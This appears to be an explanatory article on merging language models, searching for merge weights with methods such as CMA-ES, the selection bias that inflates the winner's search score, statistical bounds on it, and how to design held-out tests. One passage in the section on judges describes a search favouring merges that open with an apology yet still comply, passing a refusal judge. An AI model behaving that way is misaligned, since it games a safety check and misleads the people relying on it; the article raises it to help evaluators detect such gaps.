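# Held-out tests for merged models chosen by search

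## How models are merged and how a search picks the weights

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by arithmetic on their parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. It requires no further training, and the merged model takes no more computation to run than any one of the originals. An ensemble, which runs several models and pools their answers, takes as much computation as all of them together. Song and Zheng (2026) survey the technique in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* and describe it as a mainstream part of language-model development. Hobbyists use it too, since anyone can download fine-tuned models and combine them.

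The models combined in a merge are called experts. Each is usually a copy of the same general-purpose model that has been fine-tuned, meaning trained further, for a skill such as mathematics or Japanese. The merge weights are the proportions in which the experts are combined. One way to find them is to have a program try many settings, test the model each setting produces, and keep the model with the best score. Because that score was used to choose the model, it may overstate how well the model does on new questions. Tests that were not used in the search can show how much of the score carries over. This matters a great deal when the property being tested is a model's refusal to help with harmful requests.

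### The arithmetic of a merge

The simplest recipe is the linear merge. Write θᵢ for the list of all the parameters of model i. The merged model is then

θ = Σ αᵢθᵢ, with Σ αᵢ = 1,

where αᵢ is the merge weight of model i. Khalifa, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them*, combined 16 language models of 104 billion parameters each in this way. Their models were saved versions from separate training runs at one company, most of which a developer would normally throw away.

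A second recipe works with changes instead of whole models. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined the task vector of an expert as its parameters minus those of the model it started from: τᵢ = θᵢ − θ_base. They added task vectors together, multiplied the sum by a single scaling number λ, and put the result back on top of the base model. Later work, such as *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), gives each expert its own λ:

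θ = θ_base + Σ λᵢτᵢ.

Suppose a base model has three parameters, θ_base = (1, 2, 3), and two experts are fine-tuned from it, θ_A = (1.4, 2, 2.8) and θ_B = (0.9, 2.6, 3.4). A linear merge with a weight of 0.5 for each expert gives (1.15, 2.3, 3.1). The task vectors are τ_A = (0.4, 0, −0.2) and τ_B = (−0.1, 0.6, 0.4), and adding half of each to the base (λ = 0.5) gives the same result. The two formulas agree whenever the λs sum to 1, because the base cancels out, and differ otherwise. With λ = 1 for both experts, the merged model is (1.3, 2.6, 3.2), which no linear merge of A and B alone can produce. This model equals θ_A + θ_B − θ_base, so the base has a weight of −1.

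Both recipes assume that a parameter in a given position does roughly the same job in every expert. That fails for networks trained separately from random starting points, because the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary and averaging then mixes unrelated features. Fine-tuning from a common starting model keeps the positions aligned. Song and Zheng call the shared start the most important single factor in whether language models merge well. They also give a bound for the plain average of two models:

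ℓ(θ_avg) − ½(ℓ(θ₁) + ℓ(θ₂)) ≤ (L/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖².

Here ℓ is the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, and L measures how sharply the loss can curve. The most error that averaging can add therefore grows with the square of the distance between the models, and fine-tuning seldom moves a model far.

Changes from different experts can conflict even when the experts are aligned. In the example, A lowers the third parameter while B raises it, and adding the two gives a change of 0.2, which suits neither expert. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) alters the task vectors before combining them. It keeps only the largest entries of each vector and sets the rest to zero. For each parameter, it then chooses the sign with the greater total change and averages only the entries with that sign. Keeping the two largest entries of each vector in the example gives a combined task vector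 of (0.4, 0.6, 0.4), whereas plain averaging gives (0.15, 0.3, 0.1).

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes DARE, short for "drop and rescale". DARE sets a random share p of the task vectors' entries to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1−p), so that each entry keeps its old value on average. Another method, often TIES, then adds the task vectors. At p = 0.9 the remaining entries grow tenfold, yet fine-tuned language models lost little performance. DARE works poorly when a model's weights are far from those of its base model, for instance after a second round of large-scale pretraining.

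The greedy soup is used in a slightly different setting, where the models are many fine-tuned versions for the same task. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) ranked these versions by accuracy on a validation set (labelled examples kept out of training). Starting with the best, they added each model to the average only if the average's validation accuracy did not fall. All the models in the final average have equal weight. Because the procedure starts from the best single model and never accepts a drop in accuracy, the soup does at least as well as that model on the validation set, but not necessarily on other data.

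### How many weights there are

A merge of N experts can use one weight per expert, or N weights in total. In the linear form, the weights must sum to 1, so only 15 of the 16 weights in Khalifa and colleagues' merge can be chosen freely. A merge can also give each expert a separate weight in every layer, which makes N × L weights for a network of L layers.

Setting weights layer by layer gives the search many more numbers to choose. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) merged one Japanese and two mathematical language models, all descended from the same base model of 7 billion parameters. They count each transformer block (the repeated unit of a language model) as a layer, and also each of the two embedding layers that turn text into numbers and back. Each model has 32 blocks and therefore 34 layers, which makes 3 × 34 = 102 weights.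 Their method, DARE combined with TIES, also has a density for every weight, which is the share of the task vector kept after thinning. The full layer-by-layer version would therefore have 204 numbers to set, compared with six in the simplest version, which treats each model as one big layer.

Akiba and colleagues tried several of the finer divisions but saw no notable gain, which they attributed to their limited data, and they reported the version with six numbers. Finer control helped Wortsman and colleagues, who fitted the weights of their image models by gradient descent. Their accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark was 80.89% with one weight per model and 81.37% with one per layer. That gain of about half a point is small given that every extra weight also gives a search another way to fit the peculiarities of its own test questions.

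### The search loop

A search for merge weights repeats four steps:

1. Propose a set of merge weights.
2. Build the merged model from them.
3. Run that model on a set of questions and compute its score.
4. Use the score to decide which weights to propose next.

Each pass produces one candidate, which is a setting of the weights and the model it yields. The score in step 3 is the fitness function, and the questions used to compute it form the search set. When the loop ends, the search returns the candidate with the highest fitness.

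Khalifa and colleagues used the unweighted average over tasks as their fitness function: R(θ) = (1/T) Σ Pₜ(θ), where Pₜ is the score on task t and T is the number of tasks. A candidate that scores 63 on a coding test and 73 on an instruction-following test has a fitness of 68. A candidate that scores 58 and 78 has the same fitness, so the search ranks the two equally. Akiba and colleagues wanted a model that does mathematics in Japanese, so their fitness function was accuracy on 1,069 school-level word problems translated into Japanese. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

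Scoring a candidate takes much more computation than building it. The Japanese search tested 1,000 candidates on 1,069 questions each, which required slightly more than a million answers. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), describes scoring as the bottleneck of the whole approach and presents MERGE³, a method that reduces the computation needed for evaluation by a factor of up to 50. It estimates a candidate's ability from a small part of the questions, using statistical methods from educational testing.

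For step 4, both groups used CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) presents it as a method for "black box" problems, where one can learn only a setting's score. Merging fits that description well enough, because nobody can write a formula for how benchmark accuracy depends on the merge weights, and gradients through models of this size take a lot of computation.

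CMA-ES maintains a bell-shaped probability distribution over possible weights, with a mean, an overall width and a shape. In each round, it draws a batch of candidates from the distribution and ranks them by score. The new mean is a weighted average of the better candidates, often the top half, with the best counting most. CMA-ES then stretches the distribution in the directions where the better candidates lay, and widens or narrows it as a whole.

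Here is one such round with invented numbers. A search over two weights starts from a mean of (0.5, 0.5) and draws four candidates:

| Weights (A, B) | Fitness | Share in the new mean |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.4) | 61 | 2/3 |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 60 | 1/3 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 55 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 50 | 0 |

The mean moves to about (0.67, 0.43). If increasing A's weight keeps improving the score only when B's weight decreases, the successful candidates will line up along that diagonal. The distribution will then lengthen in that direction, and later rounds will try more candidates of the same kind. Scores affect the new mean only through the ranking, so a candidate that ranks first because the questions happen to suit it counts as much as one that ranks first on merit.

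The length of such a search varies widely. A common rule sets the batch size at 4 + 3 ln n, rounded down, where n is the number of values to tune. Akiba and colleagues tuned six values over 1,000 trials, which under this rule would be about 111 rounds in batches of nine. Khalifa and colleagues tuned 16 weights but tested only 50 candidates in all, which would be about four rounds in batches of 12. However, they started the search with the scores of the single models and two simple merges.

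Step 4 can also be done in other ways. Grid search fixes a few values for each weight and tries every combination. With eleven values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, two weights give a feasible 121 candidates, but six give about 1.8 million, which is too many to test. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of how the score depends on the weights, then tests settings where the predicted score is high or very uncertain. It suits searches with few weights where each test takes a lot of time or compute. Random search and genetic algorithms are also options. The choice of method affects how quickly the search finds high scores, but all these methods choose the final candidate by its score on the search set.

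### Why anyone searches at all

Evidence from Khalifa and colleagues goes against testing each expert model once and giving the better ones more weight, although this would take less compute than a search. One of their 16 models, trained purely on code, answered every query with code and so scored 0% on MUSR, a test of multi-step reasoning in ordinary language. Yet the best merge that the search found for MUSR and a coding test together gave this model a weight of 0.09, above the equal share of 0.0625. For another pair of tasks, the best merge gave none of the three strongest coders an especially high weight. Most of the 16 models had some weight in all of the top solutions.

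With 16 weights and 50 candidates, any single weight, including the 0.09, may partly reflect chance. The broader pattern is more convincing because it recurs across three combinations of tasks. It also fits the arithmetic above, since an expert's contribution to a merge depends on how its task vector combines with the others, which its own test score doesn't measure. Default settings are not a safe substitute for a search either. The three experts of Akiba and colleagues, merged by DARE and TIES, scored 35.2% on new Japanese problems without a search and 52.0% with one.

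### What the search has used and what it has not

A task is held-in if it counts towards the fitness function, and held-out if no decision in the search has used it. Khalifa and colleagues held out two tests, MT-Bench for conversation and LBPP for coding, to see whether the search had improved results on the held-in tasks by weakening other abilities.

New questions from a held-in task are an intermediate test. Akiba and colleagues reported their final results on 250 problems that the search had not used, but that came from the same collection as the 1,069 in the search set. A good score on them shows that the merged model has not merely fitted the search problems, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of work. Contamination can also come from earlier training. Akiba and colleagues would have preferred to search on the collection's official training questions, but makers of open mathematical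 models had already trained on those, which made the scores unreliable.

The same distinctions apply to safety tests. A static safety test is a fixed list of harmful requests, each sent to the model once. A judge, often another language model, marks each reply as a refusal or as compliance. The attack success rate is the share of requests the model complies with, so 12 compliant replies to 100 requests give a rate of 12%. A lower rate is safer. An adaptive safety test tailors its inputs to the model being tested, for example by rewording a request after a refusal. Either kind of test can be part of the fitness function or kept out of it.

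Merge weights can change safety measurements substantially. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an older language model, on toxic internet comments and computed the task vector. A classifier marked 57% of the generated texts as toxic at λ = 1, which is the fine-tuned model, and 4.8% at λ = 0, which is the original model. A negative λ, which subtracts the toxic task vector, lowered the figure to 0.8% and hardly reduced the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The experiment measured toxicity in free text, not compliance with harmful requests, and its setting is far simpler than a search over many experts. Still, a fitness function that counts only ordinary text prediction would give these three models almost the same score.

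The term "held-out validation set" can mislead in this literature. Ilharco and colleagues and Wortsman and colleagues use it for data that they held out from training but then used to choose λ or decide which models to average. In one experiment, Ilharco and colleagues searched 427 publicly available models for a task vector that would improve their own, and used such data to pick both the model and its λ. Because the data guided these choices, it counts as a search set when judging a search.

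The other expression, "unseen task", appears in *LoraHub* (2023), in which Huang, Liu and colleagues combine LoRA modules, small add-ons that change a model's behaviour while its original parameters stay fixed. (The combined module is a product of two weighted sums, so the method is a close relative of the linear merge, not an exact case of it.) For each of 27 difficult tasks, they drew 20 modules at random from a pool trained on other tasks, gave each module one weight, and tuned the weights, mainly by CMA-ES, on five solved examples of that task. They call these tasks unseen. The modules had not been trained on them, but the search had tuned the weights solely on those five examples. Scores on the remaining questions therefore show how well five examples can tune 20 weights for a given task, but not how the same merged model would do on a task for which nobody had tuned it.

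## Why the winning merge scores too well on the tests that chose it

A search set is a sample of the questions that a developer cares about. A merged model that would answer 70% of all such questions correctly might get 67% on one sample and 74% on another. Write the score of candidate k on the search set as

Sₖ = μₖ + εₖ.

Here μₖ is the candidate's true score, its average over an unlimited supply of new questions of the same kind. The sampling error εₖ is positive when the sample happens to suit the candidate. Over repeated samples, this error averages zero for a model fixed in advance but above zero for the winner of a search, because a positive error helps a candidate win.

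Suppose the search compares K candidates from a list drawn up beforehand. Let k̂ be the one with the highest observed score, and let E stand for the average over repeated samples. Then

E[S_k̂] = E[max Sₖ] ≥ max μₖ ≥ E[μ_k̂].

The left-hand inequality holds because the highest observed score is never below the observed score of the truly best candidate, which averages max μₖ. The right-hand one holds because the winner's true score cannot exceed the best candidate's. The difference between the two ends, E[S_k̂ − μ_k̂], is the selection bias, also called the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. It is never negative. A method such as CMA-ES can increase it by drawing later candidates from the region where earlier ones scored well, partly through luck on these questions.

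### How large the bias is

If a search tests 50 candidates on 200 questions and each has a true score of 70%, the standard error of each measured score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the 50 scores lies on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean. The winner will therefore score about 77.3% on average, which is 7.3 points above its true score, purely by luck.

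Merges of the same experts do not have independent errors. A question that defeats one candidate will usually defeat its neighbours too. If any two candidates' errors have correlation ρ, each error splits into a shared part and an individual part:

εₖ = √ρ · c + √(1−ρ) · uₖ.

The shared part c raises or lowers all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which candidate wins, and it averages zero. Only the individual parts uₖ produce selection bias, so the bias is multiplied by √(1−ρ). At a correlation of 0.9 this factor is 0.32, which reduces a bias of 7.3 points to 2.3.

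| Candidates | Winner's average lead, in standard errors | Bias with independent errors | Bias with correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.0 points | 1.6 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 7.3 points | 2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.5 points | 3.3 points |

The value 0.9 is only an illustration. The real correlation depends on how far apart the candidates are, and it probably rises during a search as the distribution of weights narrows.

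Candidates also differ in true ability, which reduces the role of luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the winner's overstatement in this case, with a fresh set of questions, as (1 − h²)·σ·κ. Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, κ is the multiplier in the table's second column, and h² is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from true differences. Suppose the true scores of the 50 candidates have a standard deviation of one point, and the errors are independent with the same standard deviation of 3.2 points as before. Then h² is 0.09, and the winner appears to be 7.6 points above the average candidate, but only 0.7 points of that lead are real. If true scores vary as much as the errors do, h² is 0.5. The apparent lead is then 10.3 points, and half of it is real.

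The effect can be measured on public leaderboards, which also rank many models on one set of questions. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) show that it biases the leading score upward by about δ/√N, where N is the number of questions and δ is the expected maximum of the correlated per-question errors among the closely matched models at the top. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimate that the leading score is between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high, and more than one point too high on seven of them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, their correction lowers the two leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. Seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's record score in 2025 were smaller than this correction.

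Xu and colleagues checked their estimates by choosing the ranking on half of each benchmark's questions and scoring the same models again on the other half. The leader's score was off by 2.38 points on average, and by 0.73 after correction. Leaderboard entries come from many developers, so their errors probably correlate less than those of merges from one pool of experts. The correction redraws questions at random from the benchmark, ranks the models again, and measures how far each new leader's score exceeds its original score. It also can't be applied directly to an adaptive search, because it assumes a fixed list of models. In an adaptive search the list depends on the questions, and redrawing them afterwards does not recreate the candidates that the search would have proposed with the new questions.

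The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. In the example with 50 equal candidates, reducing the bias to one point would take about 10,600 questions if the candidates' errors were independent, and about 1,060 if the errors had a correlation of 0.9.

A rule that accepts or rejects one change at a time has the same problem, even without many candidates. The greedy soup, for example, keeps a model if adding it to the average does not lower the measured validation accuracy. Suppose adding a model truly lowers accuracy by one point, and the measured change has a standard error of one point. The rule still accepts the model about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured change is on average 1.53 points better than the true one, according to a calculation in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*.

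When a language model picks its words at random, it can pass a question on one run and fail it on the next, which adds another source of luck. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) describes an evolutionary search over pipelines of small code-writing models. The search scored each candidate once on 25 problems, so one lucky problem could raise a score by four points. Scores on the main configurations fell by 5–7% when the researchers averaged five runs, and the best pipeline on re-testing did not come from the run with the highest score during the search. A merge search with randomly sampled answers has the same weakness. Averaging several runs, or always taking the model's most likely next word, removes this kind of luck but not the luck of which questions are in the search set.

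A search with a large selection bias can still pick a good model. *RoboPhD* (2026) reports tests of GEPA, an evolutionary method for improving AI agents, under a fixed evaluation budget. GEPA could try about seven candidates with 200 validation examples, and about 13 with 100. If all candidates were equally good, the smaller set would raise the selection bias by roughly three quarters. Yet the agents found with the smaller set did better on the test in all eight paired comparisons, because the benefit of trying more candidates outweighed the harm from the extra noise. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish which candidate looked best on the sample, which is all the winner's search score shows, from how well the output of the same search procedure would do, on average, on fresh data.

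### Why few weights help

A search over continuous weights has infinitely many possible winners, so how much it can overfit depends on the number of weights as well as the number of candidates it tests. To get a bound that uses the number of weights, we can restrict each weight to a grid of 20 values, which gives 20^d possible merged models for d weights.

For one model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far its score on n independent questions can stray from its true score. The probability of an error of t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). The union bound then covers the whole grid: the probability that at least one model has such an error is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, which is 20^d · 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

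t = √((d ln 20 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the grid has a search score within t of its true score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the logarithm of the number of options as the price of searching among them. The logarithm turns 20^d into d ln 20, so the gap grows only with the square root of the number of weights. For 2,000 questions and δ = 0.05 the values are:

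| Weights | Example | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | one model, fixed in advance | 3.0 points |
| 6 | the simplest version of the Japanese search by Akiba and colleagues | 7.4 points |
| 16 | one weight for each of 16 experts | 11.4 points |
| 102 | three experts with 34 layers each | 27.8 points |
| 512 | 16 experts with 32 layers each | 62.0 points |

A merged model with 16 weights and a search score of 80% has a true score of at least 68.6%, unless the sample of questions is among the 5% for which this bound fails. With 512 weights, the guaranteed minimum falls to 18%, which is too low to be useful. Bringing that minimum within 11.4 points of the search score, as it is with 16 weights, would take about 60,000 questions.

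The bound holds for an adaptive search because it covers every point of the grid at once, before the search begins. CMA-ES may use each score to choose the next candidates, and it may run for 50 candidates or 50,000, but it still ends at one of those points. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) uses the same reasoning for trained networks, arguing that if the inequality holds for all hypotheses together, it holds for the one that training selects. A search set is in this sense a small training set. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) treats choosing a model on a validation set as another case of learning from a finite set of hypotheses.

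This bound holds only under three conditions. First, the final weights must lie on the grid, so a developer who uses CMA-ES has to round them and score the rounded model. Using a finer grid, with 100 values per weight instead of 20, raises the gap for 16 weights only from 11.4 to 13.9 points. Second, the questions must be independent draws from the distribution of interest. Third, the experts must be fixed without reference to the search questions. If an expert trained on some of those questions, as Akiba and colleagues feared for the standard mathematics set, every merge containing it may score too high, and the bound no longer applies.

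Even under these conditions, the figures are pessimistic. The union bound adds up the failure probabilities as if no two models failed on the same sample, but neighbouring points on the grid are almost the same model and nearly always fail together. The bound also counts models that the search will never visit. There are about 6.6 × 10²⁰ settings of 16 weights, and Khalifa and colleagues tested 50. Finally, the bound limits the worst gap on the grid in 95% of samples, whereas selection bias is the winner's average gap. The bound of 62 points for 512 weights therefore does not mean that a layer-wise search will overfit by that much.

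One can tighten the limit on overstatement for some settings by assigning each setting h a prior probability P(h) before seeing any search question, instead of treating all settings alike. The term d ln 20 then becomes ln(1/P(h)), as *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* explains. Suppose half of the prior probability goes to settings in which all 32 layers of an expert have the same weight, and half to the full range of 512 weights. If the search ends with equal weights across layers, the limit is still 11.4 points, even though the search could vary all 512 weights. The limit is 62 points only if the winner needs different weights in different layers.

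### PAC-Bayes certificates

PAC-Bayes bounds develop this idea further by replacing the single winner with a probability distribution over weights. Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, applied them to merged models. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))).

Q is a bell-shaped distribution centred on the weights the search found, and new weights are drawn from it for each question. L(Q) is the error rate of this randomised model on new questions, and L̂(Q) is its error rate on the n search questions. P is the prior distribution, which must not depend on the search questions. Kim and colleagues centre it on equal weights for all experts. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much Q differs from P. The term ln(n/δ) accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample, and they set δ to 0.05.

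Because Kim and colleagues give both distributions a variance of 0.05 for every weight, the divergence is ten times the squared distance between their centres. If seven experts each have a prior weight of 1/7, and the search raises one weight to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the divergence is about 1.3. With 100 examples, the square root is then 21 points. It would be 20 points if the search had not moved the weights, so nearly the whole gap comes from having only 100 examples.

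The grid bound is a special case. If P is uniform over the grid and Q puts all its probability on one grid point, the divergence equals d ln 20, and the model's weights no longer have to be random. For 16 weights and 2,000 questions, the bound is 12.1 points, close to the 11.4 above.

In their image experiments, Kim and colleagues used variants of CLIP ViT-B/32, an image model with about 88 million parameters, each fine-tuned on a different dataset. For each target dataset, they merged the seven models trained on the others and tuned the merge on 100 labelled examples from the target. They computed the certificates with a somewhat tighter version of the bound. For the methods with one or seven weights, the certified error was 18 to 26 points above the error on the 100 examples. The measured test error was much closer to the error on those examples, ranging from 7 points below it to 15 points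 above it. With a separate weight for each layer, 196 in all, the certified error was 100%, so the certificates were vacuous.

| Dataset | 7 weights: search error | 7 weights: test error | 7 weights: certified maximum | 196 weights: search error | 196 weights: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 41.0% | 34.6% | 64.9% | 20.8% | 29.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 58.6% | 63.8% | 78.5% | 35.6% | 53.5% |
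| SVHN (house numbers) | 32.8% | 34.6% | 59.0% | 15.2% | 28.8% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 11.8% | 13.5% | 36.0% | 3.0% | 11.3% |
| DTD (textures) | 44.2% | 56.9% | 65.9% | 34.0% | 56.5% |

These figures are the most direct evidence here of overfitting in merged models. The layer-wise merges, which have 196 weights, had a higher test error than search error on all five datasets, by between 8 and 22.5 points. On MNIST, the test error was almost four times the 3.0% search error. The layer-wise merges still had a lower test error than the seven-weight merges on every dataset, though only just on DTD. The extra weights therefore improved the merged models but made their search scores much less reliable.

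The certificates fail for 196 weights because the weights have moved so far from equal. The published EuroSAT figures imply a divergence below 5 for seven weights and around 850 for 196. Kim and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to use the bound as the fitness function, which penalises distance from equal weights. All the certificates became non-vacuous, but the test error on EuroSAT rose from 29.2% to 47.1% because the penalty held the weights too close to where they started. The other was to tune the centre of P on half the examples and compute the certificate on the other half. Combined with the penalty, this gave EuroSAT a certified maximum error of 48.3% and a test error of 33.3%. In a comparison with seven weights, it usually produced a better certificate than tuning on half the examples and testing the result on the rest.

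The method also works for language models, within limits. Kim and colleagues merged Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with three fine-tuned versions of it on the 27 tasks of BBH, a collection of hard reasoning problems, again using 100 examples per task. They highlight the 15 tasks on which merging helped, where the certified error was 13 to 25 points above the search error. On a task about sports, the merged model made errors on 23.0% of the search examples, its certified maximum error was 42.9%, and its test error was 20.0%. On ten of the other tasks the certificate was vacuous. Even a non-vacuous certificate can be of little use, as on the hardest version of a logic puzzle, where the certified maximum error was 91.8%.

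More data reliably shrinks the gap. With 4,000 examples and seven weights, Kim and colleagues certified that the test error was within 5% of the search error on all five image datasets. That bound is tight enough for practical decisions, though a developer with 4,000 labelled examples could also keep some of them out of the search.

All these certificates cover new questions from the same distribution as the search questions, but not new tasks. A certificate for Japanese word problems would apply to further problems from the same collection, but not to coding or the refusal of harmful requests. Dalili and Mahdavi (2025), in *Model Merging via Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, derive a PAC-Bayes bound for merging across several tasks. It includes an additional term for differences between tasks, which compares each expert's error on the other tasks with its error on its own. The term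 is zero if all the tasks have the same distribution. More questions from an expert's own task do not reduce it, so the only way to learn how a merge performs on another task is to test it on that task.

### Scoring candidates on fewer questions

Using more questions reduces the selection bias but makes each candidate slower to score. With MERGE³, a method that later became part of Crisostomi's thesis, Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) instead score each candidate on as few as 20 questions. They estimate that a full search of 1,000 candidates on 1,000 questions each would take 62 days on one consumer graphics card. Their search tests 175 candidates and takes 10 to 21 hours.

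MERGE³ relies on item response theory, which models the probability that a model answers question i correctly as

1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ·γ + βᵢ)),

where γ is a list of 15 numbers describing the model's abilities, αᵢ describes which abilities the question requires, and βᵢ is its difficulty. Mencattini and colleagues fit the question parameters to published results of many models on a leaderboard. Each expert then answers the full dataset once, which gives its abilities. For a merged candidate they assume that its abilities are a weighted sum of the experts' abilities, γ = Σ λᵢγᵢ. The candidate answers only the small random subset, and these answers serve to estimate the λs. The formula then predicts how the candidate would do on all the questions it has not seen.

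The estimated fitness weights the observed answers and the predictions by the number of questions each covers. If 20 of 1,000 questions have observed answers, those answers get 2% of the weight and the predictions get 98%. A second version of the estimator gives the observed answers more weight.

If the search used the plain average over 20 questions, the selection bias would be severe. For candidates with a true score near 40%, the standard error is 11 points. Even if the candidates' scores had a correlation of 0.9, the best of 175 equally good candidates would score about 9 points too high, compared with 1.6 points for the best of 1,000 candidates on 1,000 questions. The item-response estimate should do better, because luck on the 20 questions affects it mostly through a few λs. On six existing merges, it came closer to the full-dataset score than the plain average did. But nobody had picked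 those merges for their high estimates, so the comparison doesn't measure selection bias. That would require comparing the winner's estimated fitness with its accuracy on the test questions, and Mencattini and colleagues report only the accuracy.

They do offer a theorem, but its proof contains an error at this point. The theorem assumes that the estimate for each candidate is off by at most ε on average, and concludes that the winner's expected score on the subset is within ε of the best score on the full dataset. The proof treats scores as errors to minimise and claims that E[min] ≥ min E, meaning that the average of the lowest observed error is at least the lowest average error. The inequality should be reversed, for the reason given at the start of this section, and the difference between the two sides is the selection bias. The example of 50 independent candidates at 70% refutes the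 theorem's conclusion, because each score is off by 2.6 points on average, yet the winner's score is 7.3 points too high. A companion theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the estimate is within ε for all candidates at once. The grid bound provides that kind of guarantee, but requires far more than 20 questions.

Noisy scores can also lead a search to choose a worse model. On Japanese mathematics problems, MERGE³ reached an accuracy of 34% when it scored candidates on 20 questions, 38% with 30 or 50, and 42% with 100. It tested the same number of candidates each time, and the rise is too large to be sampling error in the test, although there is only one reported result per setting. The model from the full search by Akiba and colleagues reached 49% under the same test conditions, but that search tested almost six times as many candidates, so the number of questions does not explain all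 of the remaining difference. In the first version of the MERGE³ paper, Mencattini and colleagues described the method as "preserving performance", but in the ICML abstract they claim only that it retains a large fraction of performance.

They also tried to rule out that the gains came from fitting the prompt format. They merged an Italian model with itself using the same search, and the result scored lower than the original. This is weak evidence about overfitting, because a weighted average of a model with itself is the same model whatever the weights, so the search had almost nothing to adjust and little chance to overfit.

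The final accuracies come from questions outside the 20 to 100 used to score the candidates. These test questions still influenced the search, because Mencattini and colleagues estimated the experts' abilities from their answers to the entire dataset, and the fitness function included predictions for the test questions. The advantage is probably small, since the candidates' own answers to the test questions were not used, but under the strict definition, questions that influence the fitness function this way are not held out.

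## What to hold back and how much of it

A held-out test can differ from the search set in its questions, its tasks, or how it poses and scores them. Each difference exposes another reason the winner's search score may be too high, so what a developer holds back determines which problems the test can detect.

### Questions, tasks and scorers

New questions from the held-in tasks can show how much of a merged model's score came from luck with the particular questions used in the search. That luck is the source of the selection bias described above. A developer can get new questions by splitting each task's questions at random and giving the search only one part. *SuperMerge* (2024) describes a method that tunes merge weights on validation questions, and reports accuracy on test questions from the same distribution. Test questions of this kind cannot show that a gain is specific to one task.

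Whole held-out tasks can reveal this. *SuperMerge* also covers eight held-out datasets, but seven of them test question answering, so their average mostly reflects that one skill. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) holds out whole categories. Its experts come from eight categories, including summarisation and multiple-choice questions, and its held-out tests are seven datasets from four others. Cosmos QA, a set of reading questions, is held-in there but held-out in *SuperMerge*. In *EvoGM* (2026), as in *LoraHub*, "unseen" means only that the experts were not fine-tuned on a task.

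A test with a different format or judge reveals gains that depend on how the search's questions were posed or scored. For example, if the judge in the fitness function counts every reply that opens with an apology as a refusal, a search that rewards refusals will favour merges that apologise and comply anyway. New prompts won't expose this, even on other subjects, as long as the same judge scores them. A second judge might expose it, as might a person who reads a sample of the replies. Rescoring the held-out replies with a second judge takes little compute, because the model does not have to answer again, and any change in the results must come from the change of judge. Two judges can still make the same mistakes, though, especially if both are language models trained in similar ways.

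The form of a test can reverse the conclusion. In *Data-Aware Model Merging in the Essential Subspace for Multi-Task Knowledge Aggregation*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) merged five language models of about 3 billion parameters, one of them fine-tuned for safety. They ran four safety tests with different prompts and scoring rules, including one designed to catch needless refusals. The merged model scored 28 and 43 points higher than the safety-tuned model on two tests, and 5 and 43 points lower on the other two. Its average was 5.7 points higher, but a developer who had run only one test could have reached the opposite conclusion. All four tests were static, and adaptive safety tests differ from them even more.

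### Comparing the winner with an unsearched merge

A held-out test needs a fixed order of work:

1. Split the questions and tasks before the search starts. Rewordings or translations of one question go on the same side of the split.
2. Run the search on the search set alone. This includes every choice of scaling number, prompt format and stopping time.
3. Freeze the winner's merge weights, together with the prompts, the sampling settings and the judge.
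4. Run the winner and an unsearched baseline on the held-out test, once, under the same conditions.
5. Compare the winner's lead over the baseline on the held-out test with its lead on the search set.

The uniform average of the experts is a good baseline because no score influenced its weights. Without a baseline, a fall from the search score to the held-out score is hard to interpret, since the held-out test may simply be harder. In the invented figures below, the winner always falls from 76% to 70%, and only the baseline's held-out score differs:

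| Case | Winner: search set | Winner: held-out | Uniform average: search set | Uniform average: held-out | Lead: search set | Lead: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder test | 76 | 70 | 70 | 64 | 6 | 6 |
| Overfitted search | 76 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 6 | 0 |
| Some of each | 76 | 70 | 70 | 67 | 6 | 3 |

The search did not choose the baseline, so the baseline's fall measures how much harder the held-out test is, apart from sampling error. What remains of the winner's fall is lost lead:

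winner's fall = baseline's fall + (lead on search set − lead on held-out test).

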